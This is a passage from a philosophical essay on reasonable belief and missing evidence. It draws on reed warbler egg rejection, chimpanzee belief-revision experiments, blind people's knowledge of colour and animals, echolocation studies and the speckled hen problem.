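At other rates, the best action for a warbler may not match what she should believe about her nest. Suppose 30% of nests contain a cuckoo egg. A given nest probably doesn't, but the warbler should still reject an egg, because in this calculation raising a cuckoo is much worse than losing an egg or so by mistake. Now suppose the rate is 60% and a warbler can't tell the cuckoo's egg from her own, so she rejects an egg at random. In a parasitised nest she picks the right egg only a quarter of the time, which leaves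 her with an average of about 0.6 eggs. In an unparasitised nest she always makes a mistake and is left with 2.8. On these figures, rejecting is better than accepting only if more than 66% of nests contain a cuckoo egg. At 60%, her nest probably contains one, but she should leave it there.

It also matters which belief is in question. Even if every nest had one cuckoo egg among four, a warbler that couldn't tell the eggs apart could still be 75% confident that any given egg was hers, while being certain that one of the four was not.

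Only the first explanation is about support for a belief. The harm of mistakenly rejecting its own egg may give a bird good reason to keep an egg, but it isn't evidence of who laid it. So when a bird like the UV-blind one accepts an egg, its behaviour alone doesn't show that it has good evidence that the egg is its own, or even that it believes this.

In one of Davies's experiments, researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, and the warblers rejected mimetic eggs in 56% of cases, compared with about 3% without it. Seeing a cuckoo makes it more likely that one of the eggs is foreign, but it doesn't make the eggs easier to tell apart or a mistake less harmful. This suggests that the warblers respond to evidence about whether the eggs are theirs. Great reed warblers, however, reject eggs based on how well they match, not on the sight of a cuckoo, according to *Egg mimicry not the sight of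 a common cuckoo is the cue*.

Hauber, Moskát and Bán found in *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs* that great reed warblers also change how different an egg must be before they reject it, even within a single bout of laying. A stricter threshold makes a bird throw out more foreign eggs, but also more of her own. She can move the threshold without getting any better or worse at telling eggs apart.

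Reed warblers also adjust over the years. At Wicken Fen, parasitism fell from 22% in 1985 to 2–6% in 1995–97, and the share of nests at which warblers rejected model eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies says rejection fell too quickly for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to how common cuckoos were. Natural selection could have produced a simple rule for this, such as rejecting odd eggs more readily after seeing a cuckoo, so a warbler doesn't have to weigh consequences or probabilities.

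### Testing whether choices follow the evidence

Egg rejection is a poor test of what an animal believes because one of the two possible mistakes is much more harmful than the other. A better test makes them equally harmful. If food is in one of two boxes and the only harm from choosing wrongly is getting none, the animal's best choice is the box more likely to contain it.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, used this kind of test at a sanctuary in Uganda. They ran five experiments with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. In the first, a chimpanzee got evidence for one box and chose, then got evidence for the other box and chose again. One piece of evidence was strong, a view of the food through a glass pane, and the other was weak, the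 sound of something moving when the experimenter shook the box. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the weak evidence came first than when the strong evidence did.

This result alone might only mean that chimpanzees trust their eyes more than their ears. So the second experiment used the same rattle as the strong evidence and a trail of food leading to the other box as the weak evidence. The chimpanzees again switched more often when the stronger evidence came second. This suggests that they compared the two pieces of evidence rather than giving each type a fixed value.

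The third experiment added a box with no evidence of food. The experimenter then took away the box with the strong evidence, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak evidence. They had apparently kept track of the weaker evidence even while a better option was available. But a chimpanzee that chooses the rattling box may think only that this box is more likely than the other to contain the food, without *believing* that the food is in it.

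In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees heard evidence of food in one box and saw evidence of food in the other. The experimenter then either shook the first box again, which added little to what they already knew, or let them hear another piece of food drop into it. They changed their minds more often after hearing the new piece drop. This is a sensible response to new evidence, but a chimpanzee that thought the box now held two pieces might also have switched to get more food.

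The fifth experiment tested *undermining* defeaters, which give a reason to distrust the grounds for a belief. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, so the chimpanzee might have seen only a picture, or a transparent screen, which left the evidence intact. In the sound version, the chimpanzee chose a rattling box, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The 22 chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the picture or the stone than in the control trials. The effect was about the same for sights and sounds.

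The data guide for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) includes a control for the possibility that the chimpanzees simply dislike boxes with stones in them. In this control, they saw the stone or the picture without any earlier evidence and then chose a box. The guide also lists several rival models, in which chimpanzees stick to their first choice, follow the latest evidence, or choose whatever is most noticeable. Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that their model of rational belief revision predicted the responses and that the chimpanzees explicitly weighed the evidence.

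In *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025), Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says that the chimpanzees followed the evidence about 80% of the time and that about 18 of the 20 showed the expected pattern. He also thinks many other animals would pass the first two experiments.

Scientists outside the team have mostly praised the study but are less sure what goes on in the chimpanzees' minds. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition, agrees in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the results are hard to explain without some kind of reflection. He is agnostic about what that reflection contains, since chimpanzees have no words for a thought like "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box".

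### Do animals respond to reasons?

Philosophers disagree about animal rationality partly because they use "rational" in different ways. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) distinguish rational belief from *biological rationality*, which is behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce. Accepting a cuckoo's egg where the parasitism rate is 6% may be biologically rational. But much of what plants do is also biologically rational, so Melis and Monsó say this can't be what philosophers mean when they claim that only humans are rational. They look for rationality in how an animal forms and revises its beliefs, and they distinguish two ways of responding to reasons.

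*Unreflective responsiveness* requires only sensitivity to evidence. In Melis and Monsó's example, a gazelle sees no predators at a waterhole and believes it is safe to drink. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes, drops the belief and runs. The rustle is its reason, but it does not have to think of the rustle *as* a reason. *Reflective responsiveness* requires an animal to identify something as evidence and assess how good it is. Melis and Monsó think many animals are capable of the first and some may be capable of the second.

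Opponents of animal rationality, such as Christine Korsgaard and Matthew Boyle, think rationality requires reflection, and many of them tie reflection to language. People show that they can reflect by answering questions such as "Why do you believe that?" According to Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, these philosophers accept that animals respond intelligently to new information, but deny that animals can think of reasons as reasons, and so think they lack the self-understanding that human rationality requires. An awkward consequence of this view is that children do not become rational until they are about five to seven years old.

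Melis and Monsó reply that reflection doesn't require language if an animal can respond to certain undermining defeaters. To respond to the thought "this source is unreliable", an animal must treat what the source tells it as evidence and judge that this evidence is likely to mislead. Melis and Monsó want to see the animal distrust the source immediately in a new situation, because an animal that ignores a source after many disappointments might just be tired of it. In one of their examples, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played recordings of one monkey's call to other vervet monkeys, announcing another group when no other group was there. The listeners came to pay less attention to that call and to a different call with a similar meaning from the same monkey, though they did not ignore the second call altogether.

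The chimpanzee study, published two years later, is the most direct evidence so far that an animal without language can respond to undermining defeaters. It doesn't quite settle the matter, because a chimpanzee that sees the stone might think "a stone made that noise", which is a thought about the box and not about evidence. Melis and Monsó's argument is about defeaters that require an animal to judge a source or a piece of evidence, and it isn't clear that responding to the stone requires this. In interpreting such results, Heyes (2012) warns in *Simple minds*, we shouldn't forget that animals might simply have learned to associate one thing with another, or assume that this explanation is always better than a more sophisticated one.

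Blakey and colleagues tested distrust of a source more directly, with 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person reliably indicated which of two screens hid a reward, and another was right only half the time. Both then switched to new ways of indicating a screen. If the subjects had judged the second person unreliable, they should have followed that person's new signals less often, but they followed both people about equally. They did follow the signals less in later trials, which might be a response to uncertainty.

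This is only weak evidence that the dogs couldn't judge reliability. With two screens, following someone who is right half the time is no worse than guessing, so a dog that had worked out that the person was unreliable would lose nothing by following them anyway. As with the reed warblers, what an animal does depends on the consequences of its mistakes.

### Can an animal be at fault over a missing cue?

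If the UV-sighted bird's confidence doesn't fall at all when she sees the blank shell, she has ignored evidence that she has, much like a gazelle that hears the rustle and still believes it is safe to drink. She can make this mistake without being capable of reflection. But accepting the egg isn't necessarily a mistake. Even if her confidence falls, she might do better to keep the egg, because rejecting the wrong one would do too much harm.

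The UV-blind bird can't make this mistake about the mark, because she can't see it and so can't ignore it. On Melis and Monsó's evidentialist view, her belief has to respond to the evidence available to her, such as the speckles. One could test this by changing the speckles and checking whether she changes her mind. If she doesn't, her blindness to ultraviolet doesn't excuse her failure to respond to them.

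A reliabilist could still object if the bird's way of recognizing eggs often fails where she lives. Someone who thinks justification depends on whether the believer's faculties work properly might judge her more harshly if she had lost her ultraviolet vision to an injury than if her species never had it. Korsgaard and Boyle would probably say that neither bird can be unreasonable in the way people can, though they could still ask the same question about a person who misses a cue.

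A creature that can reflect may have more ways to go wrong, because it can also ignore signs that its evidence is incomplete. Chimpanzees seem to notice some of these signs. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees pick one of two cups and then offered to swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not been able to see where the food went. Unlike a chimpanzee, which can notice that its view is blocked, the UV-blind bird has no sign that she is missing anything.

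The UV-blind bird could get such a sign from another bird. In a social-evidence experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, 22 chimpanzees chose a location and then watched a competitor choose the opposite one. They could tell whether the competitor had evidence even when they could not see what it was. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when the reverse was true, though the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). If the UV-blind bird could learn that her neighbour is good at spotting foreign eggs, and then saw the neighbour throw out an egg that looked fine to her, she would have evidence of a difference she cannot see. She could then be at fault for ignoring her neighbour.

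## What a blind person can reasonably believe

A natural way to defend the UV-blind bird is to compare her to a blind person. Suppose a blind woman, Ada, puts her hand on a ball and comes to believe that there is a ball on the table. Nobody would call this unreasonable just because she hasn't seen the ball. As an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. A blind person who believes by touch that a ball is on the table is not unreasonable for lacking the look of the ball.
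2. A creature without a given sense stands in the same relation to a cue that only this sense could detect.
3. So the missing cue does not make the creature's belief unreasonable.

The first premise is true, but not because Ada is blind. A sighted person who touches the ball in a dark room has just as good a reason to believe it is there. If Ada sat across the room and believed the ball was there without any evidence, her blindness would not make that belief reasonable. So the argument shows at most that the missing cue doesn't make a creature's belief unreasonable. The belief could still lack enough support.

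The example also differs from the bird's case because Ada's ball does look like a ball, whereas the mark really is missing from the egg. For a closer match, suppose Ada owns a red ball and her brother has swapped it for a blue one that feels exactly the same. She picks it up and believes it is hers. A sighted person would see that it isn't, but Ada can't feel the difference, so the ball's colour can't affect how confident she should be. If she knows that her brother plays this trick one day in fifty, she should be 98% confident that the ball is hers. Her belief today is false but reasonable. If she knew he did it every other day, she should suspend judgment.

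### Taking away the blind person's advantages

The second premise is right that neither Ada nor the bird has the cue as evidence. But Ada has some advantages over the bird. She knows that she lacks a sense, she can ask people who have it, and she often has another way to find out the same thing. If her belief is reasonable only because of these advantages, the comparison doesn't show that the bird's belief is reasonable. We can test whether it depends on them by removing the advantages one at a time.

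Suppose first that Ada's brother told her how often he swaps the ball and then went away, so she has nobody to ask. She should still be 98% confident. If she did have someone to ask, she might even be easier to criticise, since one could say that she should have asked.

Ada did need her brother to tell her how common the swaps are. She could not have found out on her own unless the blue ball sometimes behaved differently from the red one. The UV-blind bird has a similar problem with foreign eggs that match her own in every way she can detect, at least until a cuckoo hatches. But sighted people don't know how often someone swaps their coats for perfect copies either. We don't normally think they need to know this before believing that a coat is theirs, so it is hard to see why Ada should need to know more than they do.

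Now suppose Ada has never heard of sight or colour, so she doesn't know she is blind. If she handles the red ball and the blue one together, she will probably conclude that they are alike in every way. She would have avoided this mistake if she had known about colour. But the mistake seems reasonable, like that of the surgeon who had never heard of microbes, and it doesn't affect her grounds for believing that a ball is on the table.

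Some real people seem to be blind without knowing it. Patients with Anton's syndrome, a rare condition caused by brain damage, insist that they can see, and they describe things that aren't there. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* suggests that some of them mistake hallucinations for sight, while others are partly aware that they are blind. Either way, they are in a worse position than Ada. They keep walking into furniture, which is strong evidence that they can't see, and they claim to have visual evidence that they don't have, whereas Ada only claims to have felt a ball.

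The last advantage, and the only one Ada's belief needs, is having another way to find out. If the ball is in a sealed glass case, where she can neither touch nor hear it, and nobody tells her about it, she has no grounds for believing it is there. The UV-blind bird also has another way to find out, as long as the speckles and the nest are good evidence that the egg is hers.

A whole population that was blind and didn't know it could use touch to form beliefs about balls on tables that are as reasonable as Ada's. Humans were similarly blind to ultraviolet light and didn't know it until physicists discovered it around 1800. Anyone who sorted eggs by eye before then missed differences that some birds can see, but that hardly makes all their beliefs about eggs unreasonable.

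Sharing a limitation doesn't turn weak evidence into strong evidence, though. Suppose two equally common kinds of berry grow where these people live, one of them is poisonous, and they can be told apart only by colour. Someone who picks a berry has no good reason to believe it is safe, even though nobody in the population could do better. If berries that feel, smell and taste the same make people ill half the time, these people might also infer that there is probably a difference between the berries that none of them can detect.

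### Scarlet and the trumpet

Ada can't tell what colour a ball is by touch, so she has to rely on what people tell her or on what she can work out. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke describes a studious blind man who had tried hard to understand visible things with the help of books and friends. One day the man announced that he knew what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

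Locke used the story to argue that no explanation can give someone the idea of a colour they have never seen. He also thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but take "yellow" to mean their texture, according to Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. Locke doubts that the blind person would understand a friend who said that marigolds are yellow. This is a different worry from lack of evidence, because the friend's word may be excellent evidence that they are yellow.

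The trumpet answer may be less foolish than it sounds, because sighted people also connect colours with things they can't see, such as when they judge red to be heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age do the same, though less strongly.

### What blind people know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested two explanations of how blind people learn what animals look like. Blind people might remember descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", or they might infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. The researchers compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people in the laboratory and 35 online.

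In one task, blind and sighted participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups' results was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

If blind people mostly remembered descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. The researchers measured ease of description by how consistently sighted people used the same words for their piles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour scored highest at 0.47, followed by texture at 0.17 and shape at 0.11. Yet the groups disagreed most about colour, which counts against the idea that blind people mainly remember descriptions.

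The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they were inferring what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30% said the same of elephants, while over 95% of sighted participants said that these animals have skin. Most land mammals have fur, so this is a sensible guess for someone who has never seen or touched a hippo. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, but most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

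For sharks, the same kind of reasoning worked better than sight. Among blind participants, 55% said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are so fine that they are hard to see. Sighted people who conclude that sharks have none are a bit like the doctor who sees no viruses on the needle.

Kim and colleagues could not rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke. Blind people have felt round things but have never seen white ones, so they may learn more from a description of an animal's shape than from one of its colour. People may also just talk less about the colours of animals, though the researchers knew of no evidence for this.

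Animals may also be a particularly hard case. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree more about how similar two birds or two mammals are than about how similar two places are. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, which compared the gestures people made for different words and the features they listed, also found the largest differences for animals.

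### Colours they were told and colours they worked out

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues published a study of what about 20 blind and 20 sighted adults believed about colour. All the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, but only about half of the blind participants did. Yet the two groups had very similar ideas about how colour varies among objects of the same kind. Both thought that two lemons are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and that two stop signs are also likely to match. They also made nearly the same judgments about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them.

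Someone may not know what colour bananas are but still have good reason to think that two bananas are the same colour. Reasoning about why things have their colours can also go wrong. Rosen reports in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* that some blind participants said polar bears are black to help them absorb heat. Their answer was false, but they had a reason for it. If they had known that polar bears hunt on snow and had thought of camouflage, they might have reached the right answer by the same sort of reasoning.

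A blind person cannot work out other colours. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, and that somebody must have told them. A blind person cannot work out the colours of particular objects either. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a person born blind who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers.

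A blind person can know why clothes have the colours they do without knowing what colour this shirt is. *Consensus Paper* concludes that blind people can gain knowledge of colour only through communication. That seems right about the shirt but too strong as a general claim, since people can also infer things nobody has told them.

Hauptman and her colleagues tested such conclusions by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but not the other. Both groups expected the object that colours would help to have more of them, and the difference was about the same size in each group.

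Sighted and blind participants gave different kinds of reasons. One sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that the books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. These two people believe much the same thing on different evidence, and both seem reasonable. This fits the relativity of possession, but it isn't evidence for the relativity of support.

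Blind people also know a lot about what other people can see. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, told 20 people born blind and 40 sighted people short stories in which an observer glanced or stared at another person from right next to them, from across the street or from the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice features ranging from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt. Both groups thought that features are easier to see when they are larger, closer or looked at for longer.

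But the blind participants generally gave higher ratings, and their ratings fell less with distance. The researchers fitted a model to the ratings in which visibility is proportional to distance raised to a power. That power was −0.12 for the blind group and −0.36 and −0.26 for the two sighted groups. The researchers assumed that across the street is 25 times as far as right next to someone. In the model, moving that much farther away reduces visibility by about 32% for the blind group and by 57% to 69% for the sighted groups.

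This could matter when a blind person relies on a sighted one. Suppose Ada asks a friend whether the man across the street has a mole, and the friend says she didn't see one. If Ada overestimates how well people can see at that distance, she will treat the answer as stronger evidence than it is.

### Feeling a wall that one hears

Some blind people can detect a wall before they touch it. Denis Diderot described a blind acquaintance with this ability in 1749 and thought the man felt the air on his face. The ability became known as "facial vision". Many blind people who had it also thought they felt obstacles on their faces, while others thought they heard them. Researchers proposed many other explanations, including magnetism and electricity.

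Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach tested the main theories at Cornell University in a 1944 study, reprinted in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Research Bulletin Number 13* (1966). They had only four subjects, two blind and two sighted, all blindfolded. Each subject walked towards a wall or a large board, raised one arm on first noticing it, and raised the other after getting as close as possible without touching it.

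One of the blind subjects, ES, was certain that he detected obstacles with his skin and that the sound of his footsteps only distracted him. He said the wall "casts a shadow on my forehead". The other, Supa himself, thought he used his hearing. ES was wrong about how he detected obstacles, but he was much better at it. When both walked in shoes on a hard floor, ES first noticed the board from about 17 feet away on average, and Supa from about 4 feet.

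The researchers then removed the possible sources of information in turn:

| Condition | What it blocked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socks on a double layer of carpet | Much of the sound of footsteps | ES first noticed the board at about 8 feet |
| Thick felt veil and gloves | Air currents on the skin | All four still detected the board |
| Stopped ears, bare face | Nearly all sound | All four walked into the board in 100 trials each |
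| A steady tone through headphones | Echoes, by drowning them out | All four walked into the board in 50 trials each |

The researchers used the tone to check whether stopping the ears had interfered with the sense of touch. One sighted subject detected the board a few times with her ears stopped, by blowing hard and feeling her breath come back. The researchers told her not to blow and repeated those trials. Together with later experiments by Dallenbach and his students, the study showed that people with facial vision rely on echoes.

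### Can one rely on an ability one misunderstands?

Before the experiments, ES might have believed both that there was a wall ahead and that he could feel it on his forehead. The experiments are evidence against the second belief. Do they also show that the first was unreasonable?

A reliabilist can say it was reasonable for ES to believe that something was there, because the process that produced his belief was usually right. An evidentialist can agree, because ES had used his ability all his life and had presumably often noticed an obstacle and then touched it. Unlike Norman, the clairvoyant with no evidence of his own power, ES therefore had good evidence that his sensation occurred when something was there, whatever caused the sensation.

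It is less clear what the sensation was. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon argue that people like ES are wrong about their own experience, since they hear echoes but think they feel pressure. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* replies that people may use echoes without being conscious of them. The pressure might also be real, if people tense their faces when they expect to hit something. But the paper acknowledges that this doesn't easily explain why ES changed his mind about facial vision while wearing the veil, when one would expect him to be more worried about a collision.

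JD, one of the sighted subjects, is a harder case than ES for an evidentialist. He said that he didn't know whether he heard the wall or felt it, and that "it just suddenly appears to be there". He ran into the wall 19 times before he had completed 25 successful trials. By the end he had a record of success, but at first he had little more than a feeling that a wall was there. An evidentialist has to decide whether such a feeling is evidence by itself. If it isn't, JD's first correct beliefs about the wall were no better supported than Norman's belief about the President.

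Misunderstanding an ability can do more harm when one notices nothing than when one notices something. In a few trials the researchers secretly removed the board, and none of the subjects reported one. With so few trials we can't be sure that false alarms were rare, but if they were, ES had good reason to believe in an obstacle whenever he noticed one. What he should conclude from noticing nothing depends on how likely he was to notice an obstacle, and his theory misled him about that. He liked walking on carpet in his socks because it was quieter, although he did worse there. If he had put on earmuffs to block the distracting noise, he might have walked down a corridor, noticed nothing and concluded that the way was clear. That conclusion might even have been reasonable given what he believed about his ability, but with the earmuffs on he would have been no more likely to notice a wall than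 the UV-blind bird is to notice a missing mark.

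## When people with different abilities have the same experience

Ada and a sighted friend may reasonably believe different things about a ball because their senses give them different evidence. But two people can have the same visual experience and differ in what they can recognize, as when an expert birdwatcher and a beginner look at the same woodpecker. If only the expert can reasonably believe that it is a woodpecker, the same evidence may support different beliefs for different people, as the relativity of support implies, or the expert may have evidence that the beginner lacks.

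### One glance at a speckled hen

In the best-known example in this debate, Dora glances at a hen with 48 speckles on the side facing her. All the speckles are in plain view, but like almost everyone, she can't tell at a glance that there are 48, so if she says "48" she is guessing. If the hen had three speckles, she could tell how many there were at a glance.

Gilbert Ryle suggested the example to fellow philosopher A. J. Ayer, and Roderick Chisholm wrote an article about it in 1942. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024), Chisholm says that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice". He considers this a more serious difficulty than the possibility that someone like Dora overlooks some of the speckles.

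This is a problem for *classical foundationalism*, the view that all justified beliefs ultimately rest on beliefs about things we are directly aware of, such as our own experiences. Someone in pain seems to need no reason to believe that she is in pain other than the pain itself. By the same reasoning, Dora should need only her experience to justify believing that it contains 48 speckles. But her belief is unjustified, even though the experience makes it true. So a matching experience is not enough to justify a belief, and something else must explain why the belief is justified when there are three speckles.

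A simple model illustrates how Dora's abilities could differ in the two cases. Suppose her estimates at a glance follow a bell curve centered on the true number, with a standard deviation of 15% of that number. Her estimate would round to the true number about 73% of the time when there are three speckles, but about 5.5% of the time when there are 48. Real people are more accurate than this with very small numbers.

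In this model, Dora arrives at 48 about as often when there are 47 speckles (5.6% of the time) as when there are 48, so her estimate gives her no reason to prefer 48 to 47. She can tell small numbers apart. She arrives at three on 73% of glances at three speckles, but on only 5% of glances at two and 20% at four. She can also form a vaguer belief about the 48-speckled hen. Her estimate falls between 40 and 56 about 76% of the time, roughly as often as she gets three right.

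We can't tell from the model where the error comes from. Dora might misjudge the number of speckles in an experience that contains exactly 48, or her experience might not contain an exact number.

### Does the experience contain the number?

Ayer thought that an experience could contain many speckles but no particular number of them. Chisholm compared this to saying that victory will come in 1943 but not in any month of that year.

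Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, also think that the experience has an exact number of speckles and that people can be wrong about that number. They point out that someone can count the speckles in a mental image well or badly, and that counting would be pointless if having the image were enough to know the number. They also argue that Ayer's kind of answer can't save the idea that people are never wrong about their experiences. The image seems to be of a hen with a definite number of speckles, so if the image has no definite number, it isn't as it seems.

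The second argument is not very convincing. An experience might show that a hen has some definite number of speckles without showing which number, just as a report that thousands of people attended a march doesn't imply that the crowd had no exact size.

Munton gives a more recent version of this answer in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*. Munton traces the puzzle to *pictorialism*, the assumption that we see general properties, such as having many speckles, only by seeing more specific ones. According to Munton, vision starts from uncertainty and often provides general information without the exact detail. If so, Dora may see at a glance that the hen has many speckles without seeing that it has 48. That would explain why the glance doesn't justify believing that there are 48.

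This explanation may not work for every experience of a speckled hen. Nanay (2009) argues that the puzzle has no single solution because these experiences differ. Sometimes we don't see every speckle, as the philosopher Michael Tye says, and sometimes we do, as Fred Dretske says. Suppose Dora clearly sees each of 12 well-spaced dots on a card. She may still be unable to tell at a glance whether there are 12 or 13. Munton could say that Dora's experience shows each dot without showing the total. But an experience that shows each dot already settles how many there are, so Dora seems to have all the information but be unable to use it.

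It is also hard to say when two experiences are the same. Fantl and Howell imagine a series of pictures of hens with between 30 and 50 speckles, in which each hen has slightly more speckles than the one before. Dora probably can't tell neighbouring pictures apart, but she can tell the first from the last. If two pictures gave her the same experience whenever she couldn't tell them apart, the first would give her the same experience as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on, so the first would give her the same experience as the last. But those two look different to her. Unless a picture looks slightly different depending on which neighbour she compares it with, her experiences can differ in ways she can't detect. So when a philosopher says that an expert and a beginner have exactly the same experience, we usually have to accept this as an assumption of the example, since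 the two people could not easily check it.

### Is ability enough?

Ernest Sosa revived the problem to argue that a belief's justification depends partly on the ability that produces it. Roark's *Epistemic Justification without Virtue* sets out Sosa's two conditions. A belief must be *safe*, meaning that one would not easily hold it without being right. It must also be *virtuous*, meaning that it comes from a way of forming beliefs that normally tends to produce safe ones. Dora's belief about three speckles meets both conditions, and her guess of 48 normally meets neither. If a strange law of nature gave every hen 48 speckles, her guess would be safe but still not virtuous, because guessing is not generally a good way to form beliefs.

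Roark imagines Jeremy, who wakes up on his thirtieth birthday able to see at a glance that a hen has 48 speckles. He is as reliable and confident about 48 speckles as he has always been about three. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a similar ability in autistic twins, who saw at once that 111 matches had fallen on the floor. Roark thinks Jeremy's new belief is justified because he forms it in the same way as his old beliefs about three speckles. If his experience of a hen is the same as it was the day before, and he has no other new evidence, then that experience now supports a belief it didn't support before.

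In Roark's own objection to Sosa, Jeremy's ability comes and goes, but he can tell as soon as he looks at a hen whether it is working. Roark argues that Jeremy is justified when the ability works, but that such an unstable ability is not a virtue. Roark allows that Sosa might successfully reply that Jeremy has a stable habit of relying on the ability only when it is working. Even if that reply fails, the objection affects only theories that require stable virtues. A reliabilist with a simpler theory could say that an ability justifies beliefs whenever it is reliable.

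Sosa's opponents say Dora's experience of the 48 speckles lacks something that her experience of three would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, some reply that a person can be directly aware of an experience without being aware of everything about it, just as they can notice that a car is dark without noticing its exact shade. Richard Fumerton's theory, which Ted Poston defended against Sosa in 2007, also requires that a person be directly aware of the match between the thought and the experience. Dora can be aware of this match for three speckles but not for 48. Richard Feldman suggests that most people have no concept of what 48 speckles look like, even though they understand the number.

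Another reply, from Laurence BonJour, is that Dora must attend to a feature of her experience for it to justify a belief. Michael Pace doubts that full attention is necessary, because of an experiment by George Sperling. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of letters, and they could report only a few of the letters. But if a tone sounded just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report, they could report that row accurately. Their reports seem justified, though they had probably not attended fully to all the letters while they could see them.

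*Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) discusses a related example of Sosa's. Most people can tell by looking that a figure is a triangle, but not that a figure has 23 sides. Feldman and Conee suggest two ways a person who could see that a figure has 23 sides might have more evidence than the rest of us. The figure might look different to that person, because the experience includes a quality that Feldman and Conee call *recognition*. Or the person might have learned which look goes with having 23 sides. Both are examples of the *expansion defence*, the reply that two people who seem to have the same evidence don't, because one has further relevant evidence.

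If recognition is part of the experience, Jeremy's experience changed on his birthday, and his case is not an example of the relativity of support. This is fairly plausible, since a page of text looks different to someone who has learned to read. But Feldman and Conee also allow that someone may only *seem* to recognize something, and say that the seeming recognition is then the evidence. Suppose Dora had a strong sense of recognizing 48 speckles whenever she looked at any speckled hen. Her hit rate for 48 speckles would be 100%, but her false-alarm rate would also be 100%. On this view, she would have evidence each time that the hen had 48 speckles, at least until she counted the speckles on a few hens and found that she was wrong. Sosa would say that her belief was unjustified from the start.

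The reply about learning works best if Jeremy has had his ability for a while and has checked it by counting. But on the morning of his birthday, he hasn't learned anything about what 48 speckles look like, so someone who relies on this reply alone should say that his first belief about them is unjustified, however reliable he is.

Pace argues against both Sosa and his opponents. Suppose a woman comes to call a certain look "azure" through bad reasoning. By luck, the label is correct, and she now applies it reliably without thinking. Pace finds it very hard to believe that she is justified in thinking she is having an experience of azure. If she isn't, then neither reliability nor a true belief about which look goes with the label is enough for justification.

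Feldman and Conee would probably disagree, judging by their example of Sally, who read in an unreliable newspaper that broccoli is healthy and has forgotten where she read it. They say her belief is now justified, because she knows she is normally careful about her sources, but it isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck. They add that if she had also read about peas in a good newspaper and forgotten that source too, it would make no sense for her to give up one belief and keep the other. The woman who labels azure correctly might likewise be unable to see any difference between that label and the ones she learned properly.

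### The expert and the novice

The expansion defence is more convincing when one person has plainly learned something that the other hasn't. In Feldman and Conee's example, an expert birdwatcher and a novice get a good look at a woodpecker, and it looks exactly the same to both. The expert is justified in believing it is a woodpecker and the novice isn't. Feldman and Conee say this is because the expert knows what woodpeckers look like and would have reason to believe, for example, that any bird with that sort of bill is a woodpecker. If the novice learned this too, she would have the same justification.

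Some evidentialists think that only conscious states can be evidence, so they can't appeal to background knowledge that the expert isn't thinking about. Feldman and Conee suggest pointing instead to the expert's feelings of confidence and familiarity. Others say that the bird *seems* to the expert to be a woodpecker. Hauptfeld describes a view on which a perceptual experience combines sensations with a seeming, which draws on the perceiver's concepts, so the expert and the novice can have the same sensations but different seemings. All of these explanations give the expert more evidence than the novice, so they require only the relativity of possession.

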